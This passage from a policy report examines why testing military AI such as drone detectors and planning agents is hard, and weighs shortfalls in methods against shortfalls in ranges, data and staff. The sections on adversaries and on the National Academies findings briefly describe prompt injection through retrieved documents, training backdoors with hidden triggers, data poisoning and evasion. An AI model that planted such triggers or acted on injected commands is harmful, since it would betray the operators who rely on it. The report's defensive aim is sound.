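Conventional weapons can also perform differently in the field than in tests. A missile that works in the desert may fail in the Arctic, which is why testers take it to cold places. For an ordinary sensor, however, testers can usually use physics to estimate roughly how performance will decline. People are much worse at predicting which changes will degrade a learned detector, and this difficulty seems at least partly new. In the drone experiment, smoke and dust at the highest strength reduced image contrast almost equally, yet one detector found 39 per cent of the people in one condition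 and 6 per cent in the other.

One response is to make narrower claims. An assurance case for the detector might cover only its use in daylight, over open ground and below a certain height, with evidence for each limit. Richard and colleagues think such claims remain achievable even for AI agents, although broad claims about a whole system do not. Carmakers already define the weather, roads and speeds for which they design automated driving. Defining the conditions is harder for a battlefield, because the enemy helps to choose them.

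Testers can also replace a single failure rate with estimates that vary with the situation. *CUBICS* (2026) describes Bayesian estimates of this kind, which make better use of scarce evidence about rare failures. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) offers techniques for matching test cases to the expected conditions, and notes that existing cases often don't match. Both approaches still depend on a forecast of the conditions the system will meet in the field.

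Software can monitor incoming images during use and warn when they stop resembling the training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) studied how quickly three such tools work and how well they detect changes, using a search-and-rescue drone as an example. Speed matters on a drone because it has little computing power to spare and may have to react immediately.

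Simulation can supply scenes that are rare or dangerous to film. But artificial images differ from real ones in ways that affect a detector, as *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) notes about a well-known set of aircraft images. A detector that passes a test in simulated dusk therefore still needs to be tested in real dusk.

### Covering the combinations

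Suppose ten factors affect the detector, including light, haze, terrain, height and camouflage, and each has four levels. That gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing them all at ten minutes a flight would take about 20 years of continuous flying.

Software testers use combinatorial testing to avoid trying every combination of settings. They make sure that every pair of settings occurs together in at least one trial. Ten factors with four settings each make 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 16 combinations of settings, for a total of 720. Each trial covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen trials are enough. Testers who want more certainty can cover every group of three or four settings, which takes more trials.

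The method assumes that most faults need only a few settings to coincide. This is reasonable for hand-written programs. A programmer might write a rule for night mode and forget that it fails with one type of map, and any trial that combines the two will reveal the mistake. A neural network has no such rules. Its output depends on all the pixels together, so an error might require dusk, haze, a steep camera angle and a certain shade of paint at the same time. Two scenes with the same ten settings can also give different results because they differ in something the settings don't cover.

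Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, tried this on four AI models that answer questions about photographs. They altered the photographs in five ways, such as by blurring them, and put five kinds of typing error into the questions. Each alteration came in four strengths, giving 400 combinations of changed photograph and changed question. They collected 2.6 million answers to 1,500 questions.

They then looked at the questions that a model answered correctly both in the original form and after each of the 40 single changes. The two most accurate models got 29 and 26 per cent of these questions wrong under at least one combination of changes. Fewer than 0.6 per cent of the answers to combined changes were wrong, so an average would have hidden the problem. Sets of 25 trials that covered every pair of settings found only 53 and 57 per cent of the vulnerable questions, while trying the strongest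 changes first found 65 and 68 per cent.

The standard is demanding, because a question counts as vulnerable after one wrong answer in 400. The models were also small by current standards. The typing errors could fall on different letters at each strength, so some failures probably came from the exact letter that changed rather than from a true interaction among four factors. Still, about 90 per cent of the failed trials failed again when Wan and Wang repeated them, so covering the pairs of factors was not enough for these models.

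A test set built to cover many combinations can also differ from what the system meets in the field, because it includes rare combinations about as often as common ones. In a small experiment, *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) found that test sets resembled the training data less as the required coverage rose from combinations of two to combinations of four. The pass rate on such a set is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate in use. Testers need one set of cases for finding failures and another for estimating how often they happen.

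Testers of ordinary software also check what share of a program's branches their trials have run, but this measure hardly applies to learned systems. In most image detectors, nearly every picture goes through the same arithmetic, so a single picture "covers" the whole network. Researchers have proposed replacements, such as counting how many of the network's units the tests have activated, but the Acquisition Innovation Research Center called methods for judging whether a test set is adequate "nascent".

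The Virginia Tech team used a tool called CODEX, which began as research code for Project Maven, to measure which combinations of conditions a set of images contains. To find out which conditions matter, the team trained 31 small detectors on overhead images of aircraft and left one condition out of each detector's training data, such as a particular landscape or time of day. Leaving out a particular image resolution, landscape or time of day affected all three performance measures, while leaving out a season affected only the share of aircraft found. A random label that the team included as a control made no significant difference.

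This gives testers some evidence about which factors belong on their list. But the number of detectors to train grows quickly with the number of factors, and soon becomes impractical if combinations matter too. Testers also have to divide continuous quantities such as brightness into levels, often without a clear reason for choosing those levels. And they usually have to pick from existing images, whereas a software tester can type in any missing combination.

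Formal methods avoid sampling by proving a statement about every input of a certain kind. A proof might show, for example, that no change of less than 1 per cent in each pixel's brightness will stop a small network from detecting a given truck. But someone has to state the property mathematically, which is easy for small changes to pixels and much harder for "a truck at dusk". The proofs also require a great deal of computation for large networks.

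### Systems that change after the test

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. When developers retrain a detector, they may change all of its millions of parameters. Updates can also break conventional software, but a programmer who changes one function can often work out which parts depend on it and retest mainly those. Nobody can do this reliably for a retrained network.

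Wan and Wang found that a newer model can score better on average than the one it replaces and still fail on questions the older one answered reliably. The newer model got 75.6 per cent of the original questions right, compared with 71.5 per cent for the older one. But of the 385 questions that the older model had answered correctly under all 441 conditions, the newer one failed at least once on 78, or 20 per cent. On ten of those 78, it got even the original question wrong.

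If the Army updated its detector every week and wanted to show after each update that it misses at most 1 vehicle in 100, it would need 15,548 trials without a miss each year. When a test reveals a fault, testers commonly repair the software and restart the count from zero, which discards what the failure showed about the design and the people who built it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) compares four cautious ways of updating confidence. Under the most pessimistic, no finite number of later successes restores an assessor's confidence after a single failure.

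Old results still help testers decide where to look for failures. When Wan and Wang ordered their tests by where three other models had failed, 25 trials found about 80 per cent of the vulnerable questions, far more than the test sets that covered every pair. The Virginia Tech team suggests using Bayesian methods to carry old results forward at a reduced weight. Testers have to judge how much to reduce that weight, and those under pressure to finish will be tempted to reduce it too little.

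A system's performance can also change without a software update. The Virginia Tech team simulated a detector behind a lens and a camera, and found that its performance changed when they damaged some pixels, dimmed the image and changed the resolution. Developers also often shrink a model to fit the computer on a vehicle, and the smaller version may behave differently from the one that passed the test.

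AI agents that keep a memory can change their behaviour after testing. Richard and colleagues give the example of a system that maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch officer to the next. It carries over its own guesses along with the observations, and those guesses affect what it does later. The software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the memory would restore the tested system but remove the feature the navy wanted. The researchers suggest giving test evidence an expiry date and continuing to monitor behaviour in service. Monitoring can reveal a change only after it has begun, which may be too late for some weapons.

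### Parts that interact

Engineers usually test components first, then the assembled system. This saves work only if a component's behaviour on its own is a good guide to its behaviour in the assembly. For example, if a detector and its backup each miss 10 per cent of vehicles, both will miss the same vehicle only 1 per cent of the time, provided their errors are independent. But the three detectors that Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested all failed completely in the same low light, despite their different designs, so a backup of this kind would add nothing at dusk. Similarly, software engineers found in the 1980s that programs that different people wrote to the same specification often failed on the same inputs.

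Agents create a less familiar problem. Engineers can specify in advance what one conventional program will send to another, but an agent writes its own messages. Richard and colleagues describe a planning system that gives supply, strikes and intelligence collection to separate agents. Each agent produces a sound plan, but the three plans assume different timetables. Testing the agents separately would not find this fault, because it exists only when the plans are combined.

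The obvious remedy is to test the whole system, but this is expensive and the results can be hard to interpret. Agents perform differently from run to run, and Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the reported effects of seven out of ten recent methods for coordinating agents were smaller than this variation. Testers would have to measure the variation first and then run many more trials.

The human operator is also part of the system. When automation works well most of the time, people watch it less closely and react more slowly when it fails, a problem seen for decades in pilots using autopilot. An analyst checking the boxes that a detector draws on a screen can reject one around a hay bale, but that check won't reveal a target the detector missed. Operational testing with ordinary soldiers can reveal some of these problems. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators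 reject what the system proposes, and why. A high approval rate could mean that the system is good or that operators have stopped checking.

A simple monitor of the kind the department has described to companies could keep a drone inside its permitted area however badly the learned component behaved. It wouldn't help if that component failed to detect a truck, because the failure breaks no rule that a program could check.

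### An enemy who looks for failures

Random trials estimate how often a system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail, but an enemy will choose conditions that cause failure. If a certain paint pattern made the detector ignore a truck, and something similar appeared by chance in one scene in a million, a test with 29,956 random scenes would have about a 3 per cent chance of including it. An enemy who discovered the pattern could paint it on every truck, and the miss rate in the field would approach 100 per cent, even though the test had correctly estimated the average for random scenes.

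Weapons testers have always had to consider decoys, camouflage and jamming, and hackers search ordinary software for flaws, but learned systems give an attacker more to work with. A programmer can often fix a flaw in ordinary code by correcting the line responsible. If a pattern painted on trucks fools a network, developers can retrain the network on those trucks, but a slightly different pattern may still fool it.

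Systems built on language models have a weakness that seems more distinctive. They read instructions and data in the same form, so an enemy can hide a command in a document the system will later retrieve. Richard and colleagues point out that checking the document's format doesn't help, because a harmful instruction can be well-formed text. Testers also don't know in advance what an agent will choose to read.

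Testers can have a team attack the system. A successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness, but a failure to find one is hard to interpret because it depends on the team's skill and the time it had. No formula can convert a week of failed attacks into a failure rate, as one can for random trials. Formal proofs can rule out a whole class of attacks, but only if someone has described that class.

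Working backwards from the losses that matter also helps. The Virginia Tech team did this for a drone whose operator must be able to switch off the AI's control. It traced how jamming, false sensor signals or a lost radio link could prevent that, and proposed tests and backups for each case. The team called the study a rough sketch. The approach doesn't need a probability for each attack, but it can still miss an attack nobody has thought of.

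### People are tested on samples too

Armies already rely on people they have tested on only a sample of their tasks. A pilot qualifies after a limited number of check flights, without having to make 29,956 perfect landings, so it may seem unfair to ask more of a detector.

The objection is partly right. No finite test can give certainty about anyone or anything, and a detector can be useful without being perfect. It makes sense to compare it with the tired analyst it would assist or replace, and the commission recommended comparing AI with the best current alternative. Showing 30,000 pictures to a detector is also far easier than showing them to a person.

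Examiners can interpret a sample of a person's work because they already know roughly how people see, learn and get tired. They can also ask a candidate to explain a decision. An analyst who finds trucks at noon will find fewer at dusk, but will probably tell someone that the picture is too dark, whereas the drone detectors in the low-light experiment simply returned empty frames. An analyst's blind spot also affects only that analyst's work, while every copy of a detector has the same blind spot, so an enemy who finds it can use it against all of them on the same day.

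Given what is currently known, the same number of successful trials therefore justifies less confidence in a detector than in a person. If researchers learned to predict where detectors fail as well as instructors can predict where student pilots do, they could learn much more from a small sample. Background knowledge about people also has limits, and it is least reliable when someone has to supervise an unfamiliar machine, which is the job the military would be giving its analysts.

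## Whether the shortfall lies in methods or in ranges, data and staff

Calling the testing of military AI "immature" can mean that nobody knows a procedure that would answer the question, which is a shortfall in methods. It can also mean that a procedure exists but the department lacks the ranges, data, staff or authority to carry it out, which is a shortfall in capacity. Only research can supply a missing method. The department could start immediately on the hiring, construction and data collection needed to build capacity.

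One way to tell a shortfall in methods from a shortfall in ranges, data and staff is to ask whether testers could answer a question within a year or two if they had all the money and people they asked for. Suppose the Army wants to know how often its drone detector misses trucks at dusk over pine forest. Testers already have a method, which is to hide a few hundred trucks in a pine forest, fly at dusk for some weeks and count the misses. If they can't do this, it is because they lack a forest, drone hours or people to label the footage. Now suppose the Army wants to know whether an enemy could find a paint pattern that makes trucks invisible to the detector. More money would pay for a longer search, but if the search found nothing, testers still couldn't quantify the risk.

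Some cases are harder to classify because a procedure exists but nobody could use it. Flying every combination of ten conditions, for example, would take about 20 years. It makes most sense to count this as a shortfall in methods, because no realistic budget would be enough and a better procedure would help.

### What the National Academies found in the Air Force

The 2023 National Academies study contains findings of both kinds. The Air Force asked the committee to compare Air Force and commercial methods of testing AI, consider examples of "AI corruption" in operational conditions and under cyberattack, and recommend research that might help detect and reduce such corruption. The committee later widened the study to include how the Air Force buys AI, because it decided it couldn't make sense of the testing questions otherwise.

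The committee relied on interviews, a review of AI projects and its case study of Project Maven. It had trouble with its first task, comparing Air Force testing methods with industry's, because the projects had improvised their testing and the Air Force therefore had no standard method to compare.

The comparison the committee did make suggests that the shortfall is mostly in capacity. It thought the Air Force resembled a traditional company just starting to adopt AI rather than the technology companies that adopted it quickly. The committee credited commercial firms, especially those developing self-driving cars, with a decade of progress in testing safety-critical AI through short cycles of development and trial. If those methods work, part of the Air Force's problem is that it hasn't adopted them.

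But the committee didn't think the Air Force could simply buy what industry uses. Commercial tools for running and updating models would not meet its operational requirements, and the committee knew of no off-the-shelf product that could support training models across the Air Force's scattered operations. Nor would any product let the Air Force collect footage of a future war the way a car company can collect footage of the roads its cars will use.

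The table below lists the committee's numbered findings. The classification of each in the right-hand column is this report's judgement, not the committee's.

| Finding in 2023 | What was mainly missing |
|---|---|
| The Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for buying, integrating and testing AI | Capacity |
| Nobody below the Secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to change AI testing across the Air Force | Capacity |
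| The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, had not yet issued formal guidance on AI for the whole department | Capacity, though guidance also depends on having methods to recommend |
| Air Force work had focused on algorithms for images and language and had not fully addressed the testing of whole systems | Both |
| The Air Force had no standard way to write and assess measures of how well people and AI work together | Both |
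| Researchers tested attacks on AI with standard datasets that are inadequate for simulating attacks in operations | Methods |
| Defences designed for known attacks did not work against new ones | Methods |
| Nobody understood well how attacks affect a person and an AI system working together | Methods |
| No metrics existed for how large models affect the various tasks people use them for | Methods |

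The findings about attacks are the clearest evidence of missing methods. The committee said that making a model more resistant to attack seems to lower its ordinary performance, and that nobody understood this trade-off even on standard datasets. It also described backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training so that it behaves normally until it sees a certain trigger, such as a small symbol on a roof. The committee said that even the best available test technology may fail to detect some backdoors before the trigger appears. Unlimited staff would not solve this problem, because there are far too many possible triggers to try.

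The committee was less worried about attacks that require unimpeded access to the model. Much of the published research assumes such access, but the committee thought the normal protections on deployed Air Force systems would make these attacks impractical. This is reasonable for a model the Air Force builds and keeps to itself, but less reassuring when the system uses a model that anyone can download, since an attacker can then practise on their own copy.

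The committee thought the fundamental difficulty was instead that testers don't know what requirements to test against. Writing down in advance everything a learned system should do is hard. Part of this is a research problem, but part only requires someone to decide, for example, that the drone detector has to work at dusk.

Most of the committee's 18 recommendations concern capacity. The main one was that the Air Force should appoint a general or senior civilian as its "champion" for AI testing, with enough authority and money to change practice throughout the service. In 2022 it had given the commander of a test unit at Eglin Air Force Base the additional job of chief of AI test and operations, but the committee thought the post had too little authority. The committee also wanted the Air Force to:

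- find out what AI and testing skills its people already had, and move some of those people into testing;
- pay for more computing, storage, data collection and simulators;
- set up a group to attack its AI systems, and then test the systems against whatever the group discovered;
- write AI requirements into existing weapon programmes and test the AI as part of the weapon that carries it.

Only about four of the recommendations are mainly about research, including one to fund studies of the trade-off between resistance to attack and performance. That count is weaker evidence than it might seem about which shortfall is larger, because the Air Force had asked what it should do. The answer was therefore likely to favor steps a Secretary can order, such as appointing a champion, over discoveries that can't be ordered.

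### Where existing tests may be good enough

In the defence law for fiscal 2022, Congress asked for a broader study of military testing. The Defense Science Board responded with *Test and Evaluation* (2024), after its task force held eleven meetings with testers, laboratories and companies. The study examined AI and two other emerging technologies, hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. It is more encouraging about AI than the commission was. The board thought that the adequacy of testing depends largely on how fast a system has to change, and gave three examples.

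The first was software that recognises tanks and other major military equipment, similar to the drone detector. The board judged today's processes "generally adequate" for this software, with human testers checking each version independently. Tanks and the sensors used to find them change slowly. Developers have established ways to build such software and to collect training data that cover various environments, with and without objects that might confuse the system. Testers can measure the results by counting correct identifications and false alarms.

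This is the strongest official statement against the idea that testing any learned system needs new methods. But the board supported it with reasoning rather than trials of such a system, and each of its reasons may not hold in some cases. The drone detectors that missed everyone in low light had been trained only on clear daylight scenes, so their data did not cover the environments that mattered. Tanks change slowly, but their paint can change overnight, and the board itself compared attacks on a system's sensors to modern camouflage. The board is probably right about a fixed detector with broad training data, at least where the Army wants to know its average performance in places it has sampled. In that case the shortfall is in data, which is a matter of capacity.

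The second example was equipment for suppressing improvised bombs. Bomb makers keep adapting, so the military may have to update the equipment within days or hours, too quickly for people to run each test. The board proposed automated tests, with a human tester reviewing the overall results. The shortfall here is again mostly in capacity, because engineers know how to automate repeated tests but the department would have to build the tools.

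The third was electronic warfare equipment that learns during a battle and reacts to an enemy that is also learning. The system changes faster than a person can respond. The board suggested limiting the system's inputs and actions, having testers check those limits before deployment, and adding a detector that warns operators when incoming data no longer resemble the training data. It accepted that the system might still meet situations that no formal test had covered. Existing test methods are not enough for this case. Testers can show that a jammer won't transmit on a forbidden frequency, but a commander still wouldn't know whether it will defeat a radar that has changed its behaviour since that morning.

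The board concluded from all three technologies that test methods have to mature alongside the technology they test. It wanted the officials in charge of each critical technology to work out early what testing that technology would need. For AI, it wanted developers to write requirements that testers can check, including which decisions the system may make on its own. It also expected machines to take over much of the testing of complex software, because they can run many orders of magnitude more tests than people. Running more tests would do little to make them resemble field conditions.

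### Ranges, simulators and data

The Defense Science Board also found that the department's main test ranges and facilities had a backlog of about $6.5 billion in unfunded construction projects. They had recently received slightly more than $100 million a year for construction, and at that rate the backlog would take about 65 years to clear. The backlog covers facilities for every kind of weapon, though, and the board didn't estimate how much of the construction would help test AI.

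*Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the fiscal 2025 annual report from the Director's office (DOT&E), lists more specific gaps. Most of the chapter is about airspace, target drones, imitation enemy radars and similar equipment. For uncrewed systems, it calls for up-to-date stand-ins for enemy drones, and for safe, instrumented areas with enough radio spectrum to operate many systems at once. For autonomous systems, it recommends a credible simulated range that can run a system's real hardware and software. It also calls for better infrastructure for collecting and analysing test data automatically.

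On AI, the office wants more people with skills in software integration and data analysis, so that testers can process enough data to "quantify performance and risk of AI-enabled systems". This treats risk as something that testers could measure with enough data and analysts, which is true of a detector's average miss rate but doubtful for an undiscovered backdoor. The chapter isn't strong evidence that capacity is the main problem, though, because the office has to comment each year on the resources available for testing, and a chapter on that subject will naturally report many shortages.

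*Testing office moving toward portable testing kits for AI and autonomous systems* (DiNardo, 2024) reports that an AI workshop led by the Director's office in August 2023 concluded that no national range was ready to test fully autonomous or AI systems realistically. The office was therefore turning to portable kits, which would let testers bring some of what they need to the system. The finding makes more sense for full autonomy than for AI in general. An autonomous vehicle needs a place where it can fail safely, which may take a lot of land or airspace, whereas testers can do much of the drone detector's early testing on a computer with stored footage.

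Simulators can replace some of the missing ranges, but they cost money too. When the Navy had to find out how well the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* withstood nearby explosions, it did a physical test. The Defense Science Board reported that an assessment by simulation would have cost about three times as much.

The board's best example of a successful simulator was the Joint Simulation Environment, which the government built for the F-35 fighter. Pilots in it can face denser and more modern defences than on any open-air range. Its developers checked it by flying the same missions in real aircraft and in the simulator and comparing the results. The Air Force's operational testers then accepted it for use in the F-35's operational test, so a method exists for showing that a simulator is good enough for a particular purpose. Showing this is harder for a learned component, because it may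 react to image details that a pilot would never notice and that the simulator's designers left out.

Simulators also need information about the enemy. DOT&E warned that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the department can produce validated models of them. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two enemy threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. Tests of AI against simulated opponents would have the same limitation, and more testers or better statistics would not remove it.

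Testers and users may also not know about "hidden AI" in a system. A tester who thinks a targeting computer follows written rules will probably test it at the edges of those rules, and may never try an unfamiliar landscape. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended contract terms that make companies disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that are hard to assure. It also recommended that the department give testers and contractors a common set of validated simulation tools, so that they don't each build their own. Both proposals would improve testing without new science.

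### The staff who do the testing and the staff who check it

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that reduced the Director's office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous size. He justified the cut by saying that an internal review had found some functions that were redundant and others that the law did not require.

The cut didn't directly reduce the number of tests, because the services run those. But with fewer people, the Director's office has less time to notice gaps in test plans, such as a plan to test a detector that includes no flights at dusk. The office also had many programmes to cover, with about 270 in 2023 on the department oversight list that the Director shares with the under secretary for research and engineering.

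Nine months before the memo, the Defense Science Board had considered reorganising this oversight, either by merging developmental and operational oversight under a new director or by moving operational testing under the under secretary. It concluded that neither change was likely to make testing faster or more efficient and that both would sacrifice independence, so it recommended keeping the existing structure. Hegseth kept the structure but cut the staff, which the board had not assessed as an option. Its findings therefore provide no direct evidence about the effect of the cuts, although the board wanted the Director's office to do more, including setting requirements earlier for new technologies.

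DOT&E doesn't yet know the effect of the staff cuts. Its chapter on resources gave no figures, but said the office planned to study the makeup of the department's whole test workforce to understand the impact of "recent T&E workforce reductions" and find gaps in expertise.

The AI office is also short of staff. Its Responsible AI Division was supposed to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust in it through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, according to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports from the audit that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of the audit on the news blog Bot Mutiny, adds that the department authorised the posts in 2023. Officials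 told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the AI office restructured.

In August 2025, before the restructuring, the department lowered the AI office's rank by having it report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. Comparing that number with the division's three people is misleading, because the division provides guidance and tools that the services and agencies apply to their own systems. The audit didn't measure how well the 378 uses had been tested, but it does show that central support was limited. According to Bot Mutiny, the council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete in April 2026.

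The auditors also asked ten services and agencies about one AI use each. The Marine Corps replied that the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems. This is a shortfall in capacity, since the tools exist but the people who need them can't use them. The Air Force replied that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models, the problem CNAS wanted contracts to solve. Ten chosen cases can't show how common either complaint is.

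The department hasn't worked out who belongs to its AI workforce, so the exact size of its staff shortage is unknown. GAO had earlier recommended that the AI office set a timeline for defining and identifying that workforce. The department partially agreed and planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish. As of September 2025, it had given GAO no further information.

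The Defense Science Board described high turnover among testers in general and difficulty hiring them. The people who operate and maintain the test ranges don't count as part of the acquisition workforce, so they can't earn its professional certificates. The department's training university was developing a course on testing AI, but a lack of money limited how fast it could produce courses on new technologies.

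### Which shortfall matters more

The argument that capacity is the main limit starts with tests that the department knows how to do but hasn't done. Ordinary trials at dusk would have revealed that the drone detectors failed in low light. Such trials need footage, labels and somebody with the authority to require them, and the National Academies committee found that the Air Force lacked all three. The Defense Science Board adds that known methods are enough for at least one important class of learned system. On this view, the department hasn't yet reached the limits of the science, so it can't blame them for the shortfall.

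Haste could make the shortage worse by leaving testers too little time to use the methods they have. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the department's first AI chief, spoke at the launch of the CNAS study in 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports his warning that pressure to field AI before China does could squeeze testing, and that troops would then discover in battle that systems don't work as intended.

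The opposing argument is that more staff cannot apply methods that do not exist. If a larger team of attackers found no weakness, it still couldn't estimate the probability that one remained. New analysts couldn't measure how a large model's errors affect a task if nobody had devised a metric. Hiring could also do harm if it produced long test reports that gave commanders more confidence than the evidence justified. The committee's findings on attacks, backdoors and large models support this argument, as does the board's example of equipment that learns during a battle.

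CNAS gives some support to both explanations. It noted problems of method: technical scores for a system or its parts may not correspond directly to how well the system performs in operations, and testers still need measurable versions of principles such as "equitability". But it expected testers to solve some of them through practice, by sharing case studies and talking early and often with developers and operators. Testers of crewed aircraft built up their knowledge in much the same way.

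This weakens the case that the department should wait for better methods before it hires more testers. Some of the missing methods will have to come from people who have tested many AI systems and compared what went wrong, so staff cuts may slow the development of methods as well as their use. Experience may not solve everything, because testers learn from the failures they see, and a hidden backdoor causes no visible failure until someone triggers it.

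Whether methods or capacity is the tighter limit therefore depends on the system. For a detector that stays fixed between updates and helps analysts choose where to look, it is probably capacity, and spending on footage and trials would provide a good deal of assurance. For a system that adapts during use, or one that a capable enemy has a strong reason to attack, testers reach the limits of their methods much sooner. The 378 reported uses probably include both sorts, since the ones the auditors examined ranged from target recognition to AI agents. The department could fix much of the capacity problem by spending money in ways it already knows. The limits of current methods support the commission's call for "an entirely new type" of testing.

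## What the department's own rules treat as testable

The department's testing rules show which methods it considers ready for routine use. Its most specific rules for AI are in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), a companion to the general instruction on operational testing. The Director's office wrote the manual, which took effect on December 9, 2024. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every acquisition pathway but focuses on supervised learning, which it describes as "the most mature area" for test procedures. It does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The office committed to updating the manual when procedures for these types mature, but did not set a date or a standard for maturity.

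"Most mature" is only a relative term. The manual covers supervised learning, but the drone detectors that missed everyone in low light were built with it, so being covered by the manual doesn't mean that testers have solved the problem.

### The kinds of AI inside and outside the manual

In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples that people have labelled with the right answers. The drone detector is a typical case. People label the test footage too, so a tester can count the errors.

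In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to make a series of choices that earn a higher numerical reward. A drone might learn to search a valley this way, with a reward for each truck it finds and a penalty for using fuel. Nobody can label a single turn as right or wrong, so testers have to judge whole flights, and one different turn early on can change the rest of the flight.

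Generative AI produces new text, images or other content. A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then usually adjust it with reinforcement learning, so most chat models involve both types the manual excludes by name. The manual's glossary doesn't define any of these terms, and the office didn't list the "other advanced types".

Suppose a brigade buys a language model that drafts plans for moving fuel and ammunition. Its testers can't skip operational testing, because the general instruction still applies. A separate software manual that took effect on the same day presumably applies too. But none of the AI manual's rules on data, users or monitoring apply.

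Some of those rules would be hard to follow anyway. The testers can't check whether their planning problems were in the model's training data if the vendor keeps that data secret. Two good plans for the same convoy can also look quite different, so there is no single right answer to grade against. The testers could still write 50 new problems, have both the model and supply officers draft plans for them, and ask other officers to grade the plans without knowing which are the model's. That would measure the typical quality of the plans but would be much less useful for estimating how often rare errors occur. If none of the model's 50 plans had a dangerous flaw, the true rate of such flaws could still be nearly 6 per cent.

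The boundary is less clear for systems that mix types. The drone system might also have a language model that turns the detector's boxes into a written summary. Under the manual, testers are to consider each model in a system and the combined outcome, so the detector is presumably still covered. But if the detector marks three trucks and the summary reports an empty road, the fault is in a component the manual has no procedure for. Oddly, the manual requires test plans to account for "hallucinations", which its glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. Perhaps the office expected generative components to appear in covered systems.

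### Four datasets, and how they leak

The procedure for a covered system starts with a data plan, which every programme must have. The plan must identify four datasets and document their origin, quality and limits. In the drone example, suppose the developers have footage from 100 flights, with about the same number of vehicles in each. They divide the footage into three sets, and the testers film 20 more flights for the fourth.

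| Dataset | Use | Who works with it | Drone example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusting the network's numbers | Developers | 70 flights |
| Validation | Choosing settings, such as how long to train | Developers | 15 flights |
| Test | Measuring the finished model | Developers and testers | 15 flights |
| Independent test | Judging performance in operational conditions | Testers only | 20 new flights |

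The sets have to stay apart because a detector does better on vehicles it has met in training. Suppose this one finds 85 per cent of vehicles in footage from new flights, which fails the contract's requirement of 90 per cent. It finds 98 per cent of vehicles that also appear in its training footage. Now suppose that six of the 15 test flights filmed the same parked convoys as the training flights. Then 40 per cent of the test vehicles have leaked from the training set, and the detector scores:

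0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.902

The detector passes, although it still finds only 85 per cent of new vehicles. If the developers had split all the frames from the 100 flights at random between training and testing, nearly every test vehicle would also have appeared in training, and the score would have been about 98 per cent. Adding more footage split the same way would not correct that score.

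To prevent this, the manual requires that the independent test dataset have "no common instance" with the other three. But the office didn't define "instance". If it means a single frame, two frames of the same truck a tenth of a second apart could be split between the test dataset and another dataset without breaking the rule, and the score would stay inflated. Testers would do better to separate footage by flight, place and date.

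Information can also leak without any shared footage. Developers see the ordinary test dataset, so they can try many versions of a detector on it and submit the one with the best score. Suppose they make 20 versions that each find 85 per cent of vehicles in the long run, and the test set contains 200 vehicles. Any one version has about a 2.5 per cent chance of finding at least 180 of them and so reaching 90 per cent by luck. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one version does so is:

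1 − (1 − 0.0255)²⁰ ≈ 0.40

Versions of the same detector tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance is probably lower. Still, the winning score depends more on the number of attempts than it appears to. The independent dataset prevents this, as long as testers don't give developers detailed results after every attempt. The programme manager must set up a "trusted agent" with the testers to help maintain the test datasets.

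The independent dataset should contain both familiar and new conditions, in line with realistic scenarios. The manual does not specify the proportions, so the overall score will depend on the mix the testers choose.

### From the model alone to the field

The manual's next step after the data plan is to test the model by itself, which is optional. Testers "may" examine how the model learns, track its performance under attack, and match its abilities to the system's requirements. They may also repeat the training to check for instability, since training twice on the same data can produce different models. One argument for making this optional is that developmental testers usually study the model first, while operational testers are meant to judge the whole system. But skipping it will make failures harder to explain. If the complete drone system misses trucks, for example, the cause could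 be the network, the lens or the radio link.

Testers must test the model inside the system, running it on the planned hardware, in a simulation or in another operational environment. They must also consider what happens if developers have compressed it to fit the drone's computer, and evaluate the consequences of errors.

Operational testing must then include the users. Besides the usual questions about effectiveness and suitability, the Department of Defense wants testers to find out how well users can predict what the system will do, interpret its decisions, and react when it behaves unexpectedly. In the drone example, suppose a trial has 200 vehicles and the detector marks 170 of them. The analysts find 12 of the 30 it missed but delete five correct boxes, so the detector and analysts together find 177, or 88.5 per cent. Testers could not have predicted that result from the detector's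 own score or from a survey of how much the analysts like it.

Testers must also decide what makes a test adequate. The manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data, and checking whether the data contain the combinations of features found in the field. It sets no minimum number of trials and no passing score. Those have to come from each programme's requirements and test plan, so a programme could follow every step in the manual and still produce weak evidence.

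The manual also requires more testing against attacks than the available methods can fully support. Tests of how well a system survives combat and damages its targets must include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to build a model, and evasion, in which an attacker disguises the input. Testers can try these attacks, but they can't calculate a system's failure rate from attempts that don't succeed.

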